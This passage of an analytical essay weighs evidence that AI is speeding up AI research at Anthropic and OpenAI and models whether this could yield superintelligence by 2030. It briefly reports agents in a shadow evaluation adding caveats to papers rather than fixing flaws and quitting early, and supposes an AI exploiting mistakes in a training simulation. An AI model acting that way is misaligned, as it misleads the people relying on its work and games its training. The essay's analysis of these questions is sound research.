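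Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions on the day the report came out. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he thought that publishing exactly what caused the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. McCandlish's argument is strong for training methods, which competitors could copy, but weaker for headcounts or growth rates, from which they would learn less. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material was of each kind.

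The companies also decide who gets to examine them. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts see this as a threat to evaluators' independence, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and wide access to its systems under a separate arrangement. That arrangement doesn't let Anthropic veto their findings on risks, but it does let the company require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public.

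METR read both the public and the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This suggests that Anthropic is not exaggerating the acceleration, even though it has an interest in impressing investors. METR has also been willing to criticise the company. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. One complaint was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration well before AI could do all of the research.

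METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would block further progress over the next 12 months. This is its most consequential claim about the future and one of the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. METR says it isn't confident in the conclusion, since its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress "in the coming weeks", along with where it stands against the thresholds in its safety policy.

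### What Anthropic's other numbers add

In August, Anthropic's automation index put the share of research work that Claude "leads" at 26%. This seems at first to conflict with what the company's staff told METR, which was that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and only slightly by working independently. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

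The two accounts are consistent if Claude counts as "leading" a task that a person chose and supervised. For example, a researcher might ask Claude to find out why a training run has slowed down. Claude plans the investigation, reads the logs, tests two explanations and reports which one is right, and the researcher checks the answer before changing anything. A lab could hand over a quarter of its work in this way and still depend on people for all the decisions that determine how good the next model will be.

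The staff surveys give much larger numbers that are hard to believe. In informal Slack polls, the company's employees using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, that means finishing what used to be eight hours of work in 40 minutes, including reading, meetings and waiting for experiments.

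Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls even the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic staff reported in April very unlikely. In its May review, METR said that the survey behind Anthropic's February report had too few respondents, coarse answer options and a framing that may have influenced the replies.

Some of the exaggeration may come from confusing speed with value. In a separate survey of self-reported gains from AI tools (METR, 2026), the median respondent claimed to work 3 times as fast, but said the work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. The two can differ because people use AI for many tasks that they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. An engineer might make ten extra charts in an afternoon but learn little from the last eight. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times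 as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR saw tentative reasons to think that even these answers were too high.

According to Anthropic's records, its engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. In *When AI builds itself*, the company says this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calculated that if the new code were as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone would have more than doubled researchers' output under every standard economic model he tried.

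One common model of this type shows where such a result comes from. It assumes that

research output = code^a × other work^(1 − a)

where *a* is the weight of coding in research. With a weight of 0.4, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^0.4, or 2.3, even if the researcher does nothing else faster. But if the eightfold increase is mostly padding, and the new code is worth only three times as much as the old, the multiplier falls to about 1.6. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. Given Anthropic's own doubts about the quality of the measure, a doubling is closer to an upper estimate than a lower one. It would also refer to researchers' output and not to the company's pace of progress, which depends on compute as well.

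### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim depends heavily on how much direction the definition allows. In the same report, OpenAI says that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents had completed successfully in the previous six months. Even in October, agents succeeded on their own at only 35% of tasks of that length. A human intern who needed that much help would still be useful, but "automated" overstates how independently the system works.

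Until June, OpenAI's AI agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day a person worked. By October, each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per day, up from about half a day in May. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI daily at list prices, and the top tenth of users each used at least $23,000. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that over a tenth of researchers at times ran 16 or more agents at once.

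None of this shows that research output has grown in proportion. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much agent time produces 3.1 times as much science. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had grown a lot over the same period, which could explain much of the rise. The September report has smaller but more persuasive evidence from the office hours that several teams held for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026 until one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical help channels fell too. People now seem to be getting answers from agents instead of waiting for help.

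OpenAI's November report measures success directly. Agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without help in October, twice the share in March, but success varied widely by type of work:

| Type of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
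| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives August-to-October figures for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Because the rates differ so much, a change in the mix of tasks could raise the average even if the agents had not improved. If researchers delegated only monitoring and code for running models, with the success rates in the table, agents would succeed 36% of the time when monitoring made up 20% of requests and 57% of the time when it made up 60%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges this problem. But researchers also gave agents longer and higher-level work as the year went on, and harder requests would have lowered the average. Since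 the bias could run in either direction, a doubling over seven months probably reflects a good deal of real improvement.

OpenAI's staff also gave more modest answers than Anthropic's when asked about trade-offs. The company asked 101 of them what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If 60 people with these agents can do the work of 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is far below 12 and close to the range in METR's survey of how much value AI adds. If some respondents imagined falling back on older agents, the gain over having no AI would be larger. Three months may also be too short for a team to feel the loss of colleagues who train newcomers or start long projects.

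In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to having both a mid-career engineer as an assistant and a model from 2024. That supports OpenAI's claim to have a very good assistant. Whether the model is more than an assistant depends on who supplies the ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers responsible for the first stage of training credited people with every core idea they could name. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some of the ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had found key insights. Another had the main idea himself but got it to work only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited all their ideas to people.

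These are a few recollections, and people are poor at remembering who thought of something first in a long conversation. But they suggest that AI had begun to contribute ideas in one part of the company by late 2026. Most staff still thought they were better than the agents at judging which research directions were promising, though one of them had no confidence that this would last long.

### Why has OpenAI's index not doubled its pace?

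OpenAI's progress shows little sign of having sped up. Its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, according to iXBT. That is only 17% more than the 14 points a year Epoch reports for the whole industry since late 2024. If AI agents are the main reason Anthropic's progress doubled, OpenAI's should have sped up too, because its researchers also use agents all day.

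The comparison doesn't show how much OpenAI itself has accelerated, because it sets one company against the industry and the two periods overlap. It may also hide a recent speedup, because the start date is early enough for slower months to pull down the average. OpenAI's agents did not work more hours than its staff until June, so for most of the period AI could not have made a large difference. If the index had risen at 14 points a year for the first ten months and at 24 for the next four, the average over the 14 months to October would be only about 17 points a year.

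Still, the contrast makes it less likely that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, and more likely that Anthropic was catching up, which would affect Anthropic alone. Anthropic may have better agents or use them more effectively, but nobody has published evidence that the difference is large enough to double Anthropic's pace and leave OpenAI's almost unchanged. OpenAI also attributes its recent gains in perplexity mainly to long-term investment and only partly to automation.

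### Are agents improving quickly or hardly at all?

Naam and OpenAI draw opposite conclusions from OpenAI's data. When the company published its first chart in September, it described success rates as generally rising between January and July, while Naam saw no meaningful progress. In November, he found that the length of tasks agents complete 80% of the time had grown far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

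Both descriptions can be accurate, because they refer to different success rates. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's published percentages gives these approximate horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

In seven months, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 and the 80% horizon by about a quarter. Agents became much better at long tasks but still failed at one in five short ones. The 80% horizon is less certain because estimating it requires extending the curve far below two hours, the shortest task length in the data. The October estimate matches the 16 minutes that Naam calculated for OpenAI using a different method, but this is partly luck, since he also adjusted for faulty tools and impossible requests.

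For a researcher using an agent today, the 50% figure matters more if the results are easy to check. Take a three-hour task that an agent completes 46% of the time. Delegating it saves 83 minutes on average, before counting the time spent describing the task and checking the result. If that takes 20 minutes, the researcher still saves about an hour on average, even though the agent fails more than half the time. If it takes 90 minutes, the researcher loses time. OpenAI's staff report that they can now test an experimental tool in one day instead of several, but also that some work that looked finished contained mistakes that took a lot of effort to fix.

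The 80% figure matters more for research done without people. A project with ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, succeeds about one time in nine if nobody catches the errors. OpenAI's data are therefore consistent with AI already speeding up the company's researchers but still being far from able to replace them. This makes Naam's argument stronger against forecasts of full automation in 2027 than against METR's estimate of the current pace.

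### What happens when outsiders test agents on research

METR has tried to compare agents with people at equal cost. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, it used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. Each 1% improvement took a person roughly 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed, or about $2,500 at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour.

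METR had six models start from the March 2026 record in a contest to speed up AI training, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved nothing that survived careful checking. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. From these results METR calculates an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people would achieve the same improvement. AI would achieve more than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best models could therefore find a few quick gains for less money than a person could, but further spending brought little improvement. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were unoriginal.

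The cost of human work is very uncertain because it is based on interviews with two contributors and an AI's estimates. Newer models may do much better. OpenAI has reported a large jump for GPT-6.2 Astra on its own test of training a small model quickly. Speed contests are also the type of task on which AI improves fastest.

In July 2026, Peter Kirgis and colleagues at Princeton and the UK AI Security Institute tested AI agents on a harder type of task. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes their method, called a shadow evaluation. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and AI use to answer the same questions and write a paper. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers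 in training or found them online. The original researchers reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both outright.

The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out what went wrong. The agents could do the engineering and proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers. But they dropped those directions after testing them on poor or artificial data, and they gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day. Neither agent changed course substantially afterwards. When AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, the agents added caveats to their text instead of running new experiments. Both finished hours early and spent less than half of their budget for AI use, though their instructions encouraged them to use it all.

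Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The models were also several months older than the ones METR heard about at Anthropic in October. However, the failures match both what OpenAI's staff say about their agents' research judgement and METR's more recent finding that models could not design a useful new evaluation.

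These results don't contradict METR's estimate of a doubled pace, because the agents in the study had to work alone. An experienced researcher reading the agents' logs on the first evening could have told them that the data were too poor to rule anything out, and sent them back to the better idea. This kind of supervision is much closer to how people at Anthropic and OpenAI use AI, and it leaves the agents with the engineering, which they did well.

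## Could faster AI research lead to superintelligence within a year or two?

It could, if AI takes over AI research and each improvement in software then comes faster than the last. Nobody has shown that this would happen. Data from late 2026 suggest that this feedback loop is strong enough to speed up research substantially, but too weak to keep research accelerating without more chips and staff. That may change as AI takes over more of the work.

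### The equation behind the feedback loop

Economists describe the loop with an equation for how fast software improves. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a general version. Leaving out constants, a simple one is

g = L^a × E^(1 − a) ÷ A^d

*A* is the quality of the software, which doubles when a lab can reach the same level of ability with half the training compute. *g* is the growth rate of *A*, *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *E* is the computing power available for experiments. The weight *a* sets how much labour matters relative to experiments, and the exponent *d* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If *d* is 1, a lab whose software has doubled in quality needs twice as much research effort to keep improving at the same rate.

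While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as a lab can hire. Once AI can do all of it, better software also adds researchers, because the same chips can run more copies of the AI. If labour doubles whenever software quality does and experiment compute stays fixed, *g* rises when *a* is greater than *d*, so each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last. If each doubling also made every copy twice as productive, labour would quadruple, and *g* would rise when 2*a* is greater than *d*.

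Take ten doublings, starting in January 2027, with the first taking six months:

| Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for all ten | Finished by | Complete doublings by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times | 27 months | Spring 2029 | All ten |
| The same | 60 months | End of 2031 | Eight |
| 1.1 times | 96 months | End of 2034 | Six |

There are 48 months from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030, so only the accelerating case finishes in time. That case requires *a* to exceed *d* by about 0.32.

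Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate how scores on the capabilities index rise with compute. By that estimate, each doubling adds about 4.5 points, so ten would add 45. GPT-6 Astra scored 41 points more than GPT-4, so the accelerating case would repeat that entire advance in a little over two years without any extra chips. Nobody knows whether that would be enough for superintelligence.

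### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

Ajeya Cotra works backwards through a similar equation. She starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled and asks how much AI must be speeding up the company's researchers if AI is the cause.

The growth rate of effective compute is the growth rate of training compute plus the rate of algorithmic improvement. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, two in total. To double that total while training compute still contributes one unit, algorithms must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast. If algorithms used to provide two-thirds of progress, they would need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

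Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so *a* is one half. Doubling research output then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times, which is how she gets a labour speed-up of 4 to 9.

Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find. A lab that improves its algorithms faster also uses up the easy improvements faster, and it can't hire fast enough to make up for this. AI must therefore speed up the lab's staff more and more just to hold the new pace. She thinks the necessary speed-up may be about tenfold after several months, though it could be substantially more or less.

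The next table assumes that training compute and algorithms used to contribute equally to progress, and the answer depends heavily on this assumption. The top row uses the low end of METR's range and the middle row METR's central estimate. Both rows assume that AI causes 80% of the acceleration.

| Overall pace with AI's contribution alone | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour speed-up if *a* = 2/3 | If *a* = 1/2 | If *a* = 1/3 |
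|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 1.72 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 6 | 15 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.2 | 9 | 27 |

Cotra is right that labour must have sped up by more than the overall pace, since this holds in every row. But the labour speed-up ranges from less than 2 times to 27 times.

If a company spends its money efficiently, an input's weight should roughly equal its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries, which suggests a weight of one third for labour. OpenAI's staff said they would give up 40% of their headcount or 30% of their compute to keep the best agents. If those losses are equally harmful, labour's weight is about 0.41. However, both figures concern the number of staff, and speeding people up is worth more than adding colleagues, so the weight of speed should be higher. One half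 is only a reasonable compromise.

Anthropic has implied a lower weight. When its staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about fortyfold. In the equation, that requires a weight of about 0.3. With a weight of one half, a fortyfold speed-up of labour would make overall progress 3.7 times as fast. Redwood Research disputes Anthropic's estimate and expects that such a speed-up would much more than double the pace.

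Cotra's allowance for harder ideas fits only the low end of her range. Suppose that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year and *d* is 1. After five months at twice that pace, they are 1.6 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, so research needs 1.6 times the effort and 2.5 times the labour. That raises a speed-up of 4 to 10, as she suggests. At three times the normal pace, the same calculation raises a speed-up of 9 to 56, and nobody at Anthropic reports a figure close to 56. Her 10 is close to the average of 12 in Anthropic's informal polls, but that is weak support.

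According to her article's subtitle, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year" if the acceleration compounds. The derivation is about how much AI is helping now. Whether that help compounds depends on *d* and on what happens when there aren't enough experiments.

### Davidson's model and its condition

Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, separates the date when AI automates AI research from the speed of progress afterwards. In November he built a toy model that Lifland and colleagues used in their forecasts. It gives superintelligence in around a year if there is a software-only singularity, in which better software keeps accelerating progress until AI becomes superintelligent, even if the number of chips stays the same.

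A rough calculation, which is not Davidson's, shows how much depends on that condition. If software normally becomes three times as efficient each year, its efficiency doubles about every 7.6 months. At 2.5 times that pace, the next doubling would take about three months.

| Length of each doubling relative to the last | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times | 13 months | 15 months |
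| The same | 30 months | 5 years |
| 1.1 times | 4 years | 14 years |

If ten doublings are enough, even the slowest case reaches superintelligence around the end of 2030, because software improves so quickly at the start. If it takes twenty, the accelerating case needs only two more months, while the slowing case needs another ten years. So people who think superintelligence requires many more doublings can still forecast an early date if they accept Davidson's condition.

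The evidence for that condition is mixed. In March 2025 Daniel Eth and Davidson argued in a report for Forethought that AI software was probably improving faster than the number of human researchers was growing. In their model, this means an AI that could do all the research would accelerate progress and could build far more advanced systems within months. But labs were also adding compute for experiments, and counting it raises the estimate of how much input each unit of progress requires.

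Cunningham and colleagues include both. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, which makes *d* equal to 1. They also cite an estimate that software efficiency has grown tenfold a year, which would make *d* about 0.48. Suppose labour and experiments have equal weights. If *d* is 1 and AI research labour grows only through more copies, each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.4 times as long as the last. If *d* is 0.48 and each doubling also makes every copy twice as productive, each takes only 0.7 times as long. Estimates of past progress therefore can't establish whether progress would accelerate under full automation.

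In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) calls METR's findings a strong reason to expect full automation sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards. That seems right, because a large speed-up from AI assistance shows that automation is closer but gives less evidence about how much progress each additional AI researcher could make with the same number of chips.

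### Could a shortage of experiments stop the acceleration?

A lab with a million AI researchers and compute for twenty large experiments a month might soon have nothing useful for most of them to do. Whether it would depends on how well labour can replace experiments, which economists measure with an elasticity of substitution. With equal weights and experiment compute held fixed, research effort would grow as follows:

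| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 3.2 times | 10 times | None |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | None |

If the elasticity is below 1, even unlimited AI labour can speed up research only so much. Software progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, they think a software-only explosion is at least possible.

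They tried to measure the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a lab buys much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, compute can probably replace people. By that test, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, well above the threshold.

However, the largest models also grew over those years. If experiments have to be nearly as large as the models they are meant to improve, the price of a useful experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for the larger experiments, their estimate fell to –0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

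Neither estimate is reliable. The analysis has only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and assumes that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That ratio came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments rather than final training runs. The error would not matter if the ratio were off by the same factor every year, but if the true ratio changed, Whitfill and Wu warn that the lower estimate in particular "could be badly wrong".

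METR's finding is a reason to doubt the lowest values. If AI has made Anthropic's algorithms improve 2.4 times as fast without an unusual increase in experiments, the ceiling of 2 in the table's first row is too low. But a bottleneck could appear later, as labour grows much faster than compute.

AI researchers could also get more out of each experiment by examining the results more thoroughly, stopping failing runs early, or trying an idea on a small model before running a large test. But small tests can mislead. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a conversation between Davidson and James Tillman, discusses ideas that help only at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind modern language models. An automated lab with a small experiment budget might reject such ideas because they fail in small tests. Cunningham and colleagues cite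 work that found algorithmic gains of 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale.

Labs may have found ideas that work at large scale because they were building ever larger models and had little reason to look for others. If their supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to search for methods that work on the chips they had. Nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found.

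### Research taste and training time

People could remain a bottleneck too, if AI can't choose experiments well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the limit this sets. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and people must do the rest unaided, unlimited computing power can multiply research capacity by at most

1 ÷ (1 − α)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ, which is below 1, measures how well more work on one task makes up for less on another. If AI does 90% of tasks and σ is 0, the limit is 10. If σ is 0.5, it is 100. Either would allow a large acceleration. At 50%, the limits are only 2 and 4, so it matters a great deal whether AI can take over most of what people still do.

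But the formula may understate the importance of taste, because the choice of experiments affects the value of all the work that follows. If only five of a lab's twenty monthly experiments produce useful results, better choices could quadruple its progress without more chips. An AI with excellent taste would therefore relax the limits on both compute and people.

In a comparison by Anthropic that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models from 2025. But choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than deciding which project to start. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI made rapid gains by being very persistent and making easy discoveries that people had missed. In Christiano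 and Wiblin, Christiano also expects AI to automate AI research as it has mathematics, and to improve much faster within a year or two. The comparison with mathematics works best for ideas that can be tested quickly and with little compute. An AI can check a step in a proof almost at once, but testing a new way to train a large model may take thousands of chips for weeks.

Training also takes time. In the fastest case above, the tenth doubling of software quality takes 12 days, while a large training run takes months. An idea that requires a new model can't help the AI researchers until that model has been trained.

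Labs can shorten this delay with more efficient software. If software became eight times as efficient, a lab could reproduce a model that took three months to train in about 11 days. Or it could use part of the gain for speed and the rest for ability, by training a model for one month with 2.7 times the original's effective compute. Other improvements, such as better tools or a quicker way to run an existing model, can help the AI researchers without a new training run. Training time therefore makes progress in a matter of weeks unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against superintelligence within two years.

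### Is the loop already self-sustaining?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop while people still do much of the research. They call it self-sustaining if AI's own contribution is enough to accelerate progress with no growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. Their test multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI ability from better software > 1

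The return to research is the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They set it at 1 because both seem to have tripled each year. They estimate the gain in AI ability at 6.5 points on the capabilities index. Multiplying these two numbers by the gain in research effort per index point gives more than 1 only if that last gain is greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

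To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI gave engineers almost no benefit at the start of that period, and Anthropic's staff later claimed a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is about 9% a point, well short of 15%.

Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff exaggerated, and the threshold refers to all research effort, including compute for experiments. If labour and compute are weighted equally, quadrupling labour alone only doubles total effort, an increase of about 4% a point.

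The threshold is uncertain. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% estimate would exceed. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting that growth would lower the return and raise the threshold. The paper calls the calculation very rough and says the loop appears to be getting stronger.

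Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* estimated in September that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. According to Noahpinion, Garicano and Imas also conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That would make acceleration less likely but wouldn't rule it out, because AI could add research effort faster than ideas get harder to find.

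METR published its estimate about seven weeks after Cunningham and colleagues' paper. Cunningham works at METR, so the two are not entirely separate lines of evidence. The doubled pace may look like proof that the loop now sustains itself, but a weaker loop could produce it too. Suppose the loop has half the strength it needs. Every unit of progress from new chips and staff leads to another half unit through better AI, then a quarter, then an eighth, for a total of two. The pace settles at twice what it would have been without the loop. In general,

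long-run pace = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

where *s* is the strength of the loop as a share of what it needs to be self-sustaining.

| Estimate | Strength of the loop (*s*) | Long-run pace |
|---|---|---|
| Naam's range | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.1 to 1.25 |
| 4% per index point | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| METR's estimate with AI's contribution alone | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 9% per index point | 0.6 | 2.5 |

METR's central estimate therefore fits within Cunningham and colleagues' range but conflicts with Naam's, which is compatible only with speed-ups near the bottom of METR's range. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked forecasters whether any two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Even that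 acceleration would require a loop of only two-thirds strength if the pace then stayed constant.

The formula applies once the pace has settled, and one year of data can't show whether it has. If the loop is below the threshold, Anthropic's speed-up should level off unless the company adds chips or staff faster than before. If it is above the threshold, the pace should keep rising. thezvi quotes METR's warning of a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

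The gain per index point is still below the threshold when recalculated with Cotra's numbers. Suppose AI multiplied Anthropic's research labour by 10 over the past year, while the company's index rose by about 27 points, roughly twice the usual industry rate. With equal weights, research effort grew by about 4% per point, or about 9% if the whole increase in labour came in the last six months. METR's finding makes the high end of Cunningham and colleagues' range more believable and suggests full automation is closer, but their conclusion that the loop was not yet self-sustaining still stands.

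A self-sustaining acceleration could also stop. Suppose training has two equally expensive parts and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total cost falls by only about half, because the other part hasn't changed. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary growth spurts of this kind, since AI is likely to improve some parts of training much faster than others. Some parts can also improve only so far. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

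### Would better AI research make AI better at everything?

A loop that makes AI better at AI research would not necessarily produce superintelligence, which has to exceed people at nearly everything else as well. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help find better algorithms from the broad ones that matter for the wider economy, and think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in the narrow ones. It could bring rapid advances in mathematics, programming and parts of chemistry while AI improved much more slowly at work whose results are hard to check.

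One reason is a shortage of training data for some skills. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that an AI company can make its own training data for programming or mathematics by generating millions of problems and keeping those with answers that a computer can verify. Companies can't make data this way for negotiation or running a hospital. A lab could train an AI on a simulated hospital, but the AI might learn to exploit mistakes in the simulation.

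People who expect a fast transition reply that automated researchers could invent a method that learns as efficiently as a human, who can pick up a new job from a few weeks of examples. The AI would then need only a little data from each field. In the conversation with Tillman, Davidson argues that neither a shortage of data nor a gap between the laboratory and the real world would stop an intelligence explosion.

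A lab could at least work on efficient learning by itself. It could let an AI play fifty games of an unfamiliar board game and measure how well it plays the fifty-first. If each generation needed fewer games to reach the same level, and then fewer examples in subjects it had never trained on, that would be evidence that progress in AI research was carrying over to other fields.

Judgement would have to carry over too, and that is harder to test. If an AI advises a hospital to reorganise its emergency department, the staff may need a year to find out whether patients do better. Ten thousand copies of the AI could compare hospital records and propose alternatives overnight, but they would still have to wait for the results. To become superhuman at such work within a year or two, AI would have to learn most of what it needs from existing records, reasoning and quick trials.

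## Will chips, power and money allow progress to continue to 2030?

Chips, power and money will probably allow progress to continue at the present rate until about 2028, but not until 2030 unless AI starts to enlarge the whole economy. OpenAI has roughly quadrupled its computing power each year, and Anthropic has probably grown faster. They did this partly by spending much more money each year and partly by taking a growing share of the world's AI chips, a share that can't exceed 100%. AI would still improve during a slowdown, but each step would take longer, and only four years remain until 2030.

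Labs need compute to train new models, to run experiments that show how to train better ones, and to run finished models, which is called inference. Inference includes serving customers and running AI systems that do the lab's own research. A lab short of compute has to choose between these uses. If it cuts experiments, it finds better methods more slowly, which would also weaken the feedback loop between AI and AI research.

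Running enough AI researchers is probably the easiest of the three. Todd estimated in spring 2026 that the world's AI chips could do the work of about 100 million people at the level of GPT-5. A lab with a tenth of those chips could run the equivalent of a million researchers on a tenth of its share. Newer models may need more computation per task, but the number would still be far larger than any lab's staff.

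### What would a slower rate change?

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Companies have published little about their training runs since early 2025, so growth may already have slowed without the estimate showing it.

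The table shows what different rates would mean. The last column compares how fast effective compute would grow, on a logarithmic scale, if algorithms kept tripling in efficiency each year.

| Yearly growth of training compute | Growth over four years | Time to grow 625-fold | Pace of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 625-fold | 4 years | 100% |
| 4 times | 256-fold | 4.6 years | 92% |
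| 2.5 times | 39-fold | 7 years | 74% |
| 2 times | 16-fold | 9.3 years | 66% |
| 1.3 times (constant budget, better chips) | 2.9-fold | 25 years | 50% |

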